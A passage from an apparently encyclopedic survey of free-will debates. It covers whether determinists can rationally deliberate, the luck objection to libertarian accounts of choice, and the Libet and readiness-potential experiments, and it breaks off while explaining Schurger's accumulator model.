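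### The hiker at the fork

Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork to decide which path to take while a companion questions him. The hiker says he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, but he can't yet tell which he will take. When the companion asks whether anything will cause him to choose one path over the other, the hiker says he isn't aware of any such thing and that, as far as he can tell, the choice is entirely up to him.

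His first answer suggests what Kapitan calls the presumption of efficacy, the hiker's assumption that he would take the left path if and only if he chose to. This is close to the conditional analysis of "could", and it is not enough for a similar reason. Nadia walks into an ice cream shop, believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, it would give her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't treat chocolate as an option, even though she thinks her choice would be effective.

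Kapitan's second condition explains why. On his account, an agent takes an act to be open if and only if she presumes that:

1. she would do it if and only if she chose to;
2. for any set of her beliefs, neither her doing it nor her not doing it follows from that set.

Nadia's beliefs imply that she won't have chocolate, so that option fails the second condition. Taylor and van Inwagen require a stronger condition, that neither outcome follows from *everything* that has happened so far. The hiker's words "as far as I can tell" fit Kapitan's version better.

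Nadia still has 32 other flavours to consider. Suppose an astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of them, but hasn't said which. On the stronger condition, she can no longer deliberate rationally about all 32, so she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because she is hungry, knows what she likes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it. He thinks the same holds if she becomes a full determinist and believes that every flavour but one is ruled out. He admits that intuitions clash here and that it might take experimental psychology to settle the matter.

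### One locked door

Van Inwagen's best-known example is a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. It seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, even though his beliefs are consistent with his leaving by either one. A determinist who thinks that all her options but one are closed, and doesn't know which one is open, seems to be in the same position with every choice she faces.

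Kapitan replies that the man fails the first condition, because he doesn't believe that he would leave by the left door if he chose to. He can still deliberate about which door to *try*. The same goes for a soldier in one of Taylor's examples, who knows that his superiors have posted an order about carrying arms and will enforce it, but doesn't know what the order is. The order will determine whether he carries a weapon, whatever he concludes.

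Derk Pereboom has refined both conditions, and Caruso (2020) adopts his versions in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*. Under the first, the openness condition, Ruth can deliberate rationally about whether to take the train only if she is not certain that she will take it or that she won't. Her taking it must also be consistent with everything settled for her, or at least she must not believe that it is inconsistent. Something is settled for her if she believes it and, for present purposes, disregards any doubt about it.

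Pereboom's other condition concerns the efficacy of deliberation. Ruth must believe that if she deliberated and judged the train best, then under normal conditions she would take the train on that basis, and the same for the coach. In Dana Nelkin's version, Ruth must see her deliberation as the explanation for her doing one thing and not the other.

Unlike the man in the room, who can't believe both of the conditionals about his doors, Ruth can believe both of hers. Both can be true in a deterministic world, although she will reach only one of the two judgements. Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, objects that this defence still doesn't explain why deliberating is irrational in one kind of case and acceptable in the other.

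### Three routes to the hospital

A route-planning program illustrates the difference. It has to plan a route for a van delivering supplies to a hospital, using the following traffic data.

| Route | Distance | Speed | Waiting time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 12 km | 40 km/h | none | 18 minutes |
| River road | 9 km | 36 km/h | 5 minutes at a level crossing | 20 minutes |
| Town centre | 6 km | 15 km/h | none | 24 minutes |

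The program calculates the three totals and selects the ring road. Its code and data fix this output, but the output still depends on the comparison. If a crash had slowed traffic on the ring road to 20 km/h, that route would have taken 36 minutes and the program would have selected the river road. A program that always selected the ring road would give the same answer today, but after such a crash it would add 16 minutes to the van's trip. Inferring from determinism that the output would have been the same without the comparison confuses determinism with fatalism.

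Suppose we add to the data the fact that two of the three routes are ones the program is determined not to select. The totals don't change, so the ring road is still the best choice. Suppose instead that either the ring road or the river road is closed, with equal probability, and that a van that meets the closure loses 30 minutes. The expected time is now $18+\tfrac12\times30=33$ minutes by the ring road and 35 by the river road, so the program should send the van through the town centre.

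The closure matters because the program might send the van down a closed road. Determinism creates no such risk, because it rules out only the routes the program won't select. Similarly, the man in van Inwagen's room may choose a door and find it locked, but Ruth can't choose the coach and then discover that she was determined not to choose it.

As evidence, Caruso describes deciding what to wear one morning by considering the weather and whom he might meet, while believing that earlier causes determined his decision. An opponent can reply that he deliberated but not rationally, so the example proves little without the two conditions. In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) adds the requirement that a determinist be able to deliberate without great psychological strain as well as without contradiction, and presents a case meant to meet it.

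### A deliberator who expects manipulation

Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, describes an agent, Betty, who is supposed to meet all these conditions and still be unable to deliberate rationally. Betty can press a left button, which pays her $1,000, or a right button, which pays the money to the charity Oxfam. She has debts, but knows that other people need the money more. She also believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and that they will briefly strengthen or weaken her selfishness while she deliberates to make her press it. She doesn't know which button the coin selected.

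Cohen compares Betty with Alex, who is watching billiards on television. The player's next shot will determine which ball goes in, and Alex can't influence the shot, so he can't rationally deliberate about which ball to allow in. Similarly, the coin toss and what the neuroscientists do because of it determine which button Betty presses, and she can't influence either. Cohen then adapts Pereboom's four-case argument about responsibility, changing Betty's beliefs about the causes of her choice in the same steps as Pereboom changes Plum's history, ending with ordinary determinism. If none of these changes affects whether Betty can deliberate rationally, a determinist can't deliberate rationally either.

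Caruso replies that the causes of the shot bypass Alex, while the causes of Betty's pressing a button run through her own decision. He thinks that causal role is enough for rational deliberation, so Betty can deliberate rationally in all four cases. He accepts Pereboom's argument but rejects Cohen's because he thinks moral responsibility requires more control than rational deliberation does. Cohen had anticipated an exception for a person's own decisions and considered it ad hoc.

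But requiring only that the causes run through a decision is very weak. In Cohen's example, the neuroscientists don't change Betty's judgement about which button she has most reason to press. If they strengthen her selfishness, she will press the left button even if she has concluded that she should press the right one. Betty therefore believes that her conclusion will make no difference, much as if someone replaced the route planner's output with the result of a coin toss. She meets Pereboom's efficacy condition only because it is about normal conditions, and she knows that hers are not normal.

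Cohen points out that people can deliberate rationally even when they expect they may act against their own judgement. A millionaire can think about how much to give to charity while suspecting that she will give less than she ought to, but she can still expect her judgement to affect the amount. An ordinary determinist can expect this too, so Betty's first case differs from the last one in a way that matters. If the neuroscientists instead changed how much weight Betty gave her debts, and so changed her judgement, her action would depend on her conclusion, and it would be far less obvious that she couldn't deliberate rationally.

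### Believing that you could not do otherwise

*Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) argues that this debate has wrongly focused on belief in determinism. The difficult case is someone who believes that she never has leeway, or the ability to do otherwise, whatever her reason for believing it. A determinist may not believe this, because she may also be a compatibilist and think that she can take the coach even if she is determined not to. She could hold this view rationally even if it were false, just as the ancient physician Galen could deliberate rationally about bloodletting despite his false beliefs about it.

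Chevarie-Cossette also thinks that the usual conditions require deliberators to believe too much. James, deciding which street to take to work, may assume that each street is clear without believing it. Karen Nielsen imagines herself in the place of the climber Aron Ralston, who had to cut off his trapped hand to survive. She would doubt that she had the courage, but it would be irrational not to consider cutting off her hand. Chevarie-Cossette therefore requires only that a deliberator *not* believe that one of her options is closed to her.

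A leeway sceptic believes that she can't do anything other than what she actually does. One argument that she can't deliberate rationally is that deliberation aims at a decision, so she can deliberate rationally only if she can decide rationally. There is something wrong with deciding "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", because people use decisions to plan, and a plan to do the impossible is useless. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes that she can't do one of them, but doesn't know which. If she decides to run, she decides to do something that, for all she knows, she can't do.

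Skye might answer that once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will, and infer that she can. Chevarie-Cossette replies that this inference comes slightly too late, and that she can't make it when she doubts her own resolve. Suppose she decides to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't go. Other people in her position could say that they can go but might not, whereas Skye has to suspect that she can't go.

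She can avoid this result by distinguishing two senses of "can". In the conditional sense, she can visit her mother if she would do so after deciding to and keeping to her decision. In the other sense, determinism may rule the visit out. A plan needs only the conditional ability, which her scepticism leaves untouched. Chevarie-Cossette objects that it is ad hoc to use one sense for deliberation and another for freedom, since people exercise their freedom, if they have any, in deliberating and deciding.

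The two senses affect plans differently, though. Chevarie-Cossette allows that a person with a hundred options can deliberate rationally if she knows that one is blocked, but not if she knows that 99 are. This is plausible if the ice cream shop has run out of most flavours, since Nadia would probably order one that she can't have. But if determinism rules out 31 of the 32 flavours, she can still order the one she likes best without risking disappointment. Chevarie-Cossette is sympathetic to leeway scepticism, and he expects his way of framing the question to convince more readers than his answer to it.

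### Why not just predict the choice?

If Ruth's choice is already determined, she might hope to save effort by predicting it. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. He held that Ruth can treat the train as an available option only if her beliefs leave open a serious possibility that she will choose it, so once she is sure she will take the coach, the train is no longer available to her in this sense.

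Levi went further, holding that Ruth can't properly assign any probability to her own choice while still deliberating. The usual way to measure such a probability is to offer her bets, but betting that she will take the train would give her a reason to take it. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, answers that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure the probability here. Ruth can think it 80 per cent likely that she will choose the train, and tell her sister so, while still making up her mind.

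Even a firm belief about what one will do doesn't always prevent deliberation. Kapitan's Mr Hawkins decides at ten o'clock to take his son bowling at three. He then forgets, and just before his secretary is due to remind him, he starts to deliberate about playing golf instead. Chevarie-Cossette mentions a chess novice whose teacher has told him to castle. The novice knows he will castle, but wants to see why it is a good move before he decides to make it.

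Self-prediction has another difficulty, which is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Let $f(p)$ be what Ruth would do if she came to believe the prediction $p$. She can believe a prediction and be right only if

$$f(p)=p.$$

If a traveller choosing between the train and the coach is contrary, believing that she will take one makes her take the other, so whichever prediction she believes will be false. An observer who said nothing to her could still predict her choice perfectly. If she instead tends to do whatever she expects to do, either prediction would come true if she believed it, so the aim of being right gives her no reason to prefer one. In David Velleman's example of this second case, a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient and the nurse acts accordingly, so the doctor would have been right whichever place he named.

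A third possibility is that Ruth would take the train whichever prediction she believed. Then exactly one prediction is correct, and she could in principle discover which. But if she would take the train because it suits her better, the obvious way to discover that she will take it is to compare the train with the coach.

The route planner would have the same problem if it had to forecast its own output. Working out the output from the code and the traffic data would mean comparing the routes, so running a copy of the program would save no work. If the copy also began by forecasting its output, it would need its own copy, and so on. A shortcut, such as predicting the ring road because it was the output on nine of the last ten days, would be quicker but would give the wrong answer on the day of the crash.

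Fernandes notes that some writers, including Seth Lloyd, use this kind of ignorance to explain why agents feel that they are free. A being that knew everything, including all its own future acts, would have no such ignorance, and Kapitan concluded that it could not deliberate or choose.

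## Is an undetermined decision the agent's doing or mere chance?

If determinism is false, some decisions may stay open until the moment people make them. Libertarians think free will requires such decisions. The luck objection is that a decision left open in this way would be something like an accident. Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, found this objection so hard to answer that he called free will a mystery.

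He illustrates it with Alice, who must choose between telling the truth and lying. To fill in the story, suppose she has scraped a neighbour's parked car, and the neighbour asks whether she knows who did it. Chance could affect which considerations come to Alice's mind, how much weight she gives them, what she decides after weighing them, or whether she carries out her decision.

Suppose it is undetermined whether Alice remembers that the neighbour is short of money. If she remembers, she will judge that she ought to own up and will do so, but if she doesn't, she will lie. Either way, her decision follows from her judgement. People can't choose which memories occur to them, so Alice loses no control that she would have had in a deterministic world.

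Chance is a more serious problem when it affects how an agent weighs reasons. If Alice thinks of the same things each time but sometimes, by chance, gives embarrassment more weight, her judgement is no longer a reliable guide to what she cares about. Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe argued that decision-making is a continuous undetermined process, and that the luck objection fails because it assumes a separate chance event. *Bad luck once again* replies that this doesn't help, because only chance explains which choice the process ends in.

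If chance enters at the decision itself, Alice can think of everything relevant, conclude that she ought to own up, and then decide to lie. The luck objection is mainly about this case.

Chance can also come after the decision, as when Alice decides to own up but it is undetermined whether she will get the words out. This makes her less reliable, but if she gets them out, owning up is still something she did. Robert Kane gives the example of a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop by hitting it. If the glass breaks, he may well be responsible for breaking it, even if it was undetermined whether it would break. But this kind of chance doesn't give anyone the freedom libertarians want, because the only alternative to doing what one decided is failing to do it.

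### Running the choice again

Van Inwagen imagines that God repeatedly returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before Alice chose and lets it run on. If her choice is undetermined, she tells the truth in some replays and lies in others. Suppose each is equally likely. In 1,000 replays, there is about a 95 per cent chance that she tells the truth between 469 and 531 times. Anyone watching would come to think of the next replay as they would a coin toss. The original choice was just like the replays, so it seems that it was a matter of chance too, and that Alice didn't control it. Nobody can rerun a person in this way, though researchers can do something similar with a language model.

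Laura Ekstrom objected that the argument works only if words such as "chance" and "luck" change meaning partway through. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* therefore restates it without those words, as a challenge to explain how a free choice differs from an openly randomised outcome. If a device in Alice's brain made her tell the truth or lie with equal probability, the replays would look the same as before. A libertarian then has to say what Alice does in the original case that she doesn't do when the device produces the outcome.

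The replays alone don't prove that she does nothing more. If God returned the universe to a moment before Alice tried to remember the neighbour's finances, chance in her memory could produce the same even split, and so could chance in whether she gets her words out. The frequencies show that something was undetermined, but we also need to know what it was to judge how much control she had.

Alfred Mele's version of the argument needs only two possible worlds with the same laws and the same past up to the moment when Alice decides. She decides to tell the truth in one and to lie in the other. Since nothing about her character, reasons or efforts before that moment differs between the worlds, the difference between the decisions seems to be just luck. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Decision Making* describes an undetermined brain as if it had a tiny roulette wheel inside. A man makes a series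 of bad decisions about a gun, and each time he would have made a better one if the ball had landed one slot away. It is hard to say whether his bad luck excuses him.

Compatibilists face this problem as well as libertarians. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, points out that many compatibilists have no doubt that we have free will but don't claim to know whether determinism is true. They are therefore committed to saying that free will is also possible in an undetermined world.

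### Why this rather than that?

An agent can make an undetermined decision for a reason. If Alice owns up to causing damage because she thinks her neighbour deserves the truth, she acts for a reason, even though she might have lied. If she had lied, her reason would have been to avoid paying for the damage. But she had both reasons in either case, so neither seems to explain why she owned up rather than lied.

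Similarly, if you catch an illness from the passenger next to you on a bus, the contact explains why you fell ill, but not why you fell ill rather than the person on her other side. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the cases, and Mele's two worlds do not differ before the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a reply that Christopher Franklin has developed in more detail. Alice's reasons for honesty made her more likely to own up, and caused her to do so. If she had lied, her reasons for lying would have explained that decision in the same way. On this view, whichever decision she makes, we can explain why she made it rather than the other.

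This explains the pattern of Alice's decisions better than it explains any one of them. Suppose her reasons make it 90 per cent likely that she will own up. They explain why she does so in most replays. But in the remaining tenth she lies, even though she has the same reasons and they are just as strong.

A libertarian can accept this and deny that it matters. To require that an earlier difference account for every decision is to require determinism, and it isn't obvious that control needs such an explanation. Pereboom therefore states the objection in terms of control. His target is event-causal libertarianism, the view that undetermined events, such as someone's wanting something at a certain time, are the only causes of free actions. Suppose an agent's moral motives favour one decision and her self-interest favours the other about equally strongly. After everything that could influence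 the decision has done so, it is still open which decision she will make, and nothing about her is left to settle it. Pereboom calls this the disappearing agent argument.

### Putting the chance earlier

One way to keep chance out of the decision is to place it earlier. Daniel Dennett sketched such a model in 1978, and Mele later developed one in detail. In the first stage, an undetermined process affects which considerations come to mind. In the second, the agent judges what is best given those considerations, and her judgement can determine her decision. If God reran Alice's choice from before she remembered the neighbour's finances, she might or might not own up, but if he reran it from just afterwards, she would own up every time.

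Mele lets chance affect only which beliefs come to mind, and only in cases where the agent wouldn't control this even if determinism were true, so she loses little or no control. She gains what he calls ultimate control, because nothing outside her at any time before she decides is enough to bring about her decision.

But the two-stage model is hard to combine with the usual reasons for being an incompatibilist. It isn't up to Alice whether she remembers, and it isn't up to her that she will own up if she remembers. Incompatibilists normally accept a principle, much like van Inwagen's rule Beta, which implies that owning up isn't up to her either. Someone who rejects the principle to defend the model gives up an important argument that determinism rules out free will.

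The first stage doesn't seem to need real indeterminism. A pseudo-random process could bring considerations to mind in just as varied an order, and Alice would judge them just as well. The model differs from an ordinary compatibilist account in that no cause outside the agent is sufficient for her decision, which matters only to someone who already thinks such a cause would take away her freedom.

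### Torn decisions and double efforts

Other libertarians keep the chance in the decision itself. Mark Balaguer imagines Ralph, who must decide whether to move to New York or stay in Mayberry and has equally strong reasons for each. Balaguer calls this a torn decision. On his view, if nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasoning and choosing settles where he will live, then Ralph settles it, because his deciding settles it. Since Ralph is torn in every replay of the decision, we should expect him to choose differently in some of them.

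This shows that nothing else made the decision for Ralph. It is less clear that he controlled it, because nothing outside a radium atom determines when it decays, and nobody thinks the atom controls its decay. Still, chance does little harm in Ralph's case, because he has good reasons for whichever choice he makes, and no other choice would have served his reasons better.

Kane looks instead at people in a moral conflict. Alice believes she ought to own up but is strongly tempted not to, so she makes an effort to resist. Kane holds that this effort has no exact strength, much as a particle may have no exact position and momentum, and that this leaves the outcome undetermined. Choices like this help form a person's character. If Alice's character later determines what she does, she can be responsible for that too, because her earlier undetermined choices helped form it.

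Kane argued that comparing two possible worlds can't refute his view, because efforts without an exact strength can't be exactly the same in both. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji replied that the comparison still works if the efforts are as similar as such efforts can be.

Kane's other reply uses the example of the man who breaks the tabletop. If Alice owns up, she has, like him, succeeded at something she was trying to do, even though her success was undetermined. This doesn't cover the replays in which she lies, so Kane later proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose honesty and one to choose the lie. Whichever she chooses, she then succeeds at something she was trying to do.

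Critics doubt that it is rational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. Bratman's example of a player of two linked video games shows that trying for two incompatible results can be sensible, but the player would be happy to hit either target, whereas Alice, in trying to be honest, is trying not to lie. Even if she can make both efforts at once, they can make her choice free only if she makes them freely, just as the man is responsible for breaking the table only if he hit it freely. Kane answers that her earlier free choices shaped those efforts, but no earlier free choice could have shaped the efforts behind her first one.

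Mele and Kane both reply that those first choices belong to young children, who have very little responsibility. Mele imagines a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although until then there was a chance that he would decide to take it. The boy seems to deserve at least some credit. As he grows up, his choices change how likely he is to behave well or badly, and his responsibility gradually increases. The example is appealing, but the luck objection, if it works, shows that the boy had no control over which decision he made, so it applies even if he needs only a little control to be slightly responsible.

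Libertarians also have to explain what indeterminism adds to control, since the same beliefs and desires could cause the same decision in a deterministic world. Kane answers that an undetermined agent has dual control, which she can exercise in either of two ways, while a determined agent can exercise hers in only one. If the luck objection is right, though, an agent can be able to decide either way without controlling which way she decides.

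### Does it help if the agent is the cause?

Agent-causal theories seem well placed to reply to Pereboom, because they count the agent herself as a cause, in addition to earlier events. Timothy O'Connor holds that a free decision consists in the agent causing herself to have an intention. Helen Steward thinks that agents have a two-way power to act or refrain at a given moment. In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, she calls the problem the Challenge from Chance and describes it as the difficulty of seeing how indeterminism could give us control and not merely leave events open. Stockdale (2024) says in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility* that Steward accepts that the problem is real and tries to solve it with her own libertarian theory.

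The comparison of worlds applies here too. In one world Alice causes a decision to tell the truth, and in another, exactly like it until then, she causes a decision to lie. Nothing earlier accounts for the difference. An agent-causal theorist can reply that the difference is no longer just luck, because it lies in how Alice used her free will. That is a fair answer if causing a decision in this way is exercising control over it. But someone who didn't see how Alice controlled which decision occurred may find it just as hard to see how she controlled which decision she caused.

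O'Connor's theory also makes it harder to say how reasons explain decisions. He holds that Alice's desire to be fair explains her decision if she had that desire beforehand and the intention she causes is an intention to own up in order to satisfy it. The desire needn't cause any part of the decision. Other explanations do cite causes. If we say that lightning started a fire because the bushes were dry, we mean that the dryness helped cause it. Randolph Clarke avoids the problem by holding that Alice and her reasons cause the decision together.

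Some philosophers now hold that all kinds of things, not just agents, are causes in this basic sense. This makes agent causation less mysterious but also less special. An electron might then be an undetermined cause of what it does, just as Alice is. The difference would be that Alice acts for a purpose, but event-causal theories and many compatibilist theories also allow for that.

### Loose physics and organised brains

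Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that both sides mistakenly picture indeterminism as what they call "determinism-plus-randomness". In this picture, the brain is a deterministic system that a random quantum event occasionally interrupts, like the roulette wheel in the gun owner's head. They point out that neurons are noisy all the time, and that there is no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on a single firing of a single neuron, let alone on one particle.

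Potter and colleagues propose "pervasive indefiniteness" in place of this picture. A limited region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, but an object's exact position would take infinitely many digits to specify. They conclude that such quantities are definite only up to a certain number of digits. In the baker's transformation, where each step depends on one more digit of the starting position, a point with only twenty definite digits would then have no fixed course after twenty steps. Brains and weather systems are chaotic too, so their present physical state would leave their future open. Potter and colleagues also cite simulations of three black holes in which the later paths depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they take to be the smallest possible length.

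The argument for this has gaps. A system can contain very little information and still be deterministic. Two binary digits are enough to describe the four-state system used earlier to explain List's view, yet each of its states has exactly one successor. Potter and colleagues also say that Bell's theorem, together with the experiments that support it, seems to rule out hidden variables that would make quantum mechanics deterministic. But it rules out only theories in which influences are local, and Bohm's deterministic theory is nonlocal. They claim in their title that the universe is not deterministic, but their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that nobody is entitled to assume that brains are deterministic.

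Their more interesting claim is about how an organism controls what it does if many futures are always physically possible. It must somehow do what it wants and prevent all the other things that could have happened. They argue that the low-level laws leave some "causal slack", so an organism's organisation can help settle what happens without breaking any law.

Suppose, as a simple model, that Alice's decision depends on a majority vote among 101 noisy cells. Because her reasons favour honesty, each cell independently votes for the truth with a probability of 0.6. No single vote is determined, but the majority favours the truth in about 98 replays out of 100. With 1,001 cells, the majority would almost never go the other way. Unreliable parts can therefore make up a system that reliably does what its reasons favour, so noise in Alice's neurons does not show that her decisions are random.

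This doesn't yet answer the luck objection. The more reliably the vote follows Alice's reasons, the less leeway she has. If her reasons are balanced and each cell votes for the truth with probability 0.5, she has plenty of leeway, but the system's organisation no longer explains why the vote went one way and not the other.

*Reframing the Free Will Debate* leaves the objection to a companion paper, *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025). There, Potter and Mitchell argue that most versions of the objection rely on outdated ideas about indeterminacy and about how brains reach decisions. They say that on their own model an action can be both undetermined and under the agent's control. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) accepts that randomness alone isn't enough for acting freely and doesn't even help much. His main point is that physics at the lowest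 level doesn't settle everything. Mitchell likewise objects that there is no evidence that people's beliefs and desires at a given moment completely determine what they will do.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on the companion paper, replies that on this account control emerges only when the organism constrains the chance events inside it. If so, indeterminism is something control has to overcome, and it can't make a choice more the agent's own than it would have been in a deterministic world. This seems a sound criticism of the claim that indeterminism increases responsibility. Potter and Mitchell can still say they have shown something worthwhile, that an organism doesn't need determinism to be in control.

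In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff objects to Mitchell from the opposite direction. He argues that fixing the probability of his choice constrains him as much as fixing the choice would. Suppose physics gives a 90 per cent chance that he will water his dragon tree. If watering it were entirely up to him, there would be no reason to expect him to do it in about 900 of 1,000 replays of the same situation.

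### The same objection to List

Christian List tried to avoid the problem of determinism by finding indeterminism at the psychological level. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that this exposes him to the luck objection, whatever the physics is like. Kokko thinks chance is a problem because it makes people less responsive to reasons. If you have correctly concluded that A is better than B but might still choose B, you are worse off than someone whose conclusion determines their choice. A one-in-a-million chance of choosing B would do almost no harm, but only because it would almost never change the choice.

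The problem arises in List's four-state example, where Ruth is undecided in both state 1, which leads to the train, and state 2, which leads to the coach. The two states must differ in some way. If they differ in something that matters to her, for example if she has remembered that coaches make her sick only in state 1, a full description of her psychology would distinguish them, and the branching would disappear. If they differ only in something like when a neuron fires, her choice depends on something unrelated to her reasons.

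List and Wlodek Rabinowicz answer a similar worry by distinguishing the options that are possible for an agent from those she endorses. They hold that she acts freely only if she endorses the option she takes and could have taken another. This lets List say that Luther was able to recant. Kokko asks whether Luther might still have recanted, given what he endorsed. If he might have, then he was lucky not to, and "Here I stand" is an odd way to express luck. If not, then his values determined what he did, and there was determinism at the psychological level after all.

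Kokko recommends accepting the determinism. In his amended version, the options must be open when we leave the agent's way of choosing out of the description, but that way of choosing should determine which one she takes. A kleptomaniac who steals in every shop lacks freedom because something besides his reasons has closed the other options. Ruth's reasons also close the coach option, but the purpose of deliberating is to close options in this way. Kokko notes that the models of choice List uses have this form, with a set of options and a rule that selects from it.

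The amendment protects the agent's control, but the resulting view looks like ordinary compatibilism. Ruth could have taken the coach only in the sense that nothing except her own reasoning ruled it out. Kokko admits that this won't satisfy every incompatibilist.

His claim that chance does harm whenever it has an effect is also too strong. If two buses are equally good, Ruth loses nothing by leaving the choice between them to chance. Sometimes an agent does better by acting randomly than by following any fixed rule.

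### Intending to be random

In the game of matching pennies, you and an opponent each put down a coin without seeing the other's. If both show heads or both show tails, your opponent wins 1 from you. Otherwise you win 1. Let $p$ be the probability that you play heads and $q$ the probability that your opponent does, and suppose that the two choices are independent. Your opponent's average gain per round is

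$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If you play heads with a probability of 0.6, an opponent who notices can play heads every time and win an average of 0.2 a round, or about 20 over 100 rounds. If you play heads with a probability of 0.5, your opponent wins nothing on average, whatever he does.

Playing heads half the time works only if your opponent can't predict each choice. If you alternated between heads and tails, an opponent who spotted the pattern could win every round. One way to be unpredictable is to toss a second coin out of sight and copy the result. A pseudo-random generator would do equally well if your opponent couldn't work out its next output. Some animals also seem to make themselves hard to predict.

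Kokko asks why anyone who wanted to choose randomly would think about the options. In matching pennies, you think about the odds. You can conclude that playing heads with a probability of 0.5 is best, and form an intention to play whatever the hidden coin shows. When it shows heads, you play heads intentionally, because the coin showed heads. You have no reason to prefer heads to tails, and you would be playing badly if you acted on such a reason.

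If Alice tossed a coin to decide whether to tell her neighbour the truth, and lied because it landed tails, she couldn't excuse herself by saying she didn't control how it landed. She chose to give lying an even chance, and her neighbour could blame her for that. This doesn't show that the undetermined choice in van Inwagen's example is Alice's doing, because there she never decided to leave the matter to chance.

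## Do brain recordings show that decisions precede conscious intentions?

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment on arbitrary acts. The participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than a second later, just as a good matching pennies player has no reason to prefer heads to tails in a particular round. Libet concluded that the brain starts to bring about such an act before the person is aware of intending it. If this were true of decisions in general, people would be badly wrong about what their conscious intentions do.

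Libet built on a discovery that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke made in 1965. They used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity while people made the same movement repeatedly at irregular intervals. They lined up the recordings at the moment each movement began and averaged them. The average voltage drifted a few microvolts in the negative direction over a second or more before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke called this drift the readiness potential and took it as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement. The neurobiologist John Eccles speculated that people must become conscious of their intention before the drift begins, and Libet decided to test this.

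His experiment went as follows:

1. The participant watched a spot move quickly round a clock face.
2. She flexed her right wrist whenever she liked. Libet told participants to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.
3. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on her arm recorded when the muscle contracted.
4. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of the urge to move.

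Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, gives these average timings:

| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the participant had planned when to move | 1,000 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, if she had not | 550 milliseconds |
| She becomes aware of the urge | 200 milliseconds |
| Last moment at which Libet thought she could stop | 50 milliseconds |

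Even in unplanned movements, the brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. A cause can't come after its effect, so Libet inferred that the conscious urge did not start the process. But he thought the participant could still consciously veto the movement in the 150 milliseconds or so after the urge appeared.

The inference requires that the brain has already decided on the movement when the readiness potential begins, and that people become aware of their intention at roughly the time they report. Later experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

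### Reading a choice from brain activity

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues found signs of a choice even earlier than Libet had. They asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or a right button whenever they liked, then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, on the brain activity that preceded each kind of press. The classifier predicted the button correctly about 60 per cent of the time from activity several seconds before participants thought they had decided, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

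This is a small improvement. Knowing for certain which of two equally likely buttons someone will press is worth one bit of information. A prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth

$$1+0.6\log_2 0.6+0.4\log_2 0.4\approx 0.03\ \text{bits}.$$

A slight leaning towards one button would be enough to produce 60 per cent accuracy. Suppose Ruth can take either of two equally good buses to the station, and has taken the number 12 on 60 of the last 100 trips. You could predict her next bus with 60 per cent accuracy before she has decided which one to take.

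Recordings from single neurons gave a clearer signal. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (2011), Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman reported on 1,019 neurons in twelve patients who moved a finger whenever they chose. Over the 1.5 seconds before the reported decision, more and more of these neurons changed their firing rate. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the researchers could detect an upcoming decision with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it. Guessing would have been right half the time if a decision was as likely to be coming as not.

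Researchers got these results by looking back from decisions they already knew about. Predicting each movement in advance from a continuous recording is harder, because similar activity may also occur when no movement follows. *Predict or classify* takes its title from this difference. According to *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), one team predicted movements from the EEG only about 0.62 seconds ahead on average, with 78 per cent accuracy. The readiness potential starts well before that point.

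### A ramp with no early decision

Looking backwards from a movement can also make the decision to move seem to begin earlier than it did. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argued that this had happened with the readiness potential.

They started from a standard model of how people make decisions about what they see. A driver who sees a vague shape in fog gathers evidence until there is enough to conclude that it is a car, and then brakes. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues proposed that their brains used the same mechanism, with a weak, constant push towards moving in place of the evidence, and random fluctuations in neural activity added to it. At each small time step $\Delta t$, the level of activity $x$ changes by

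$$\Delta x = I\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t} - k\,x\,\Delta t.$$

Here $I$ is the constant push, which they call the imperative. It represents the participant's need to move before too long. At each step, $\xi$ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $c$ sets how large the fluctuations are. The last term is a leak, which drains away a proportion $k$ of the activity per second. The level starts at zero, and the person moves shortly after it reaches a threshold.

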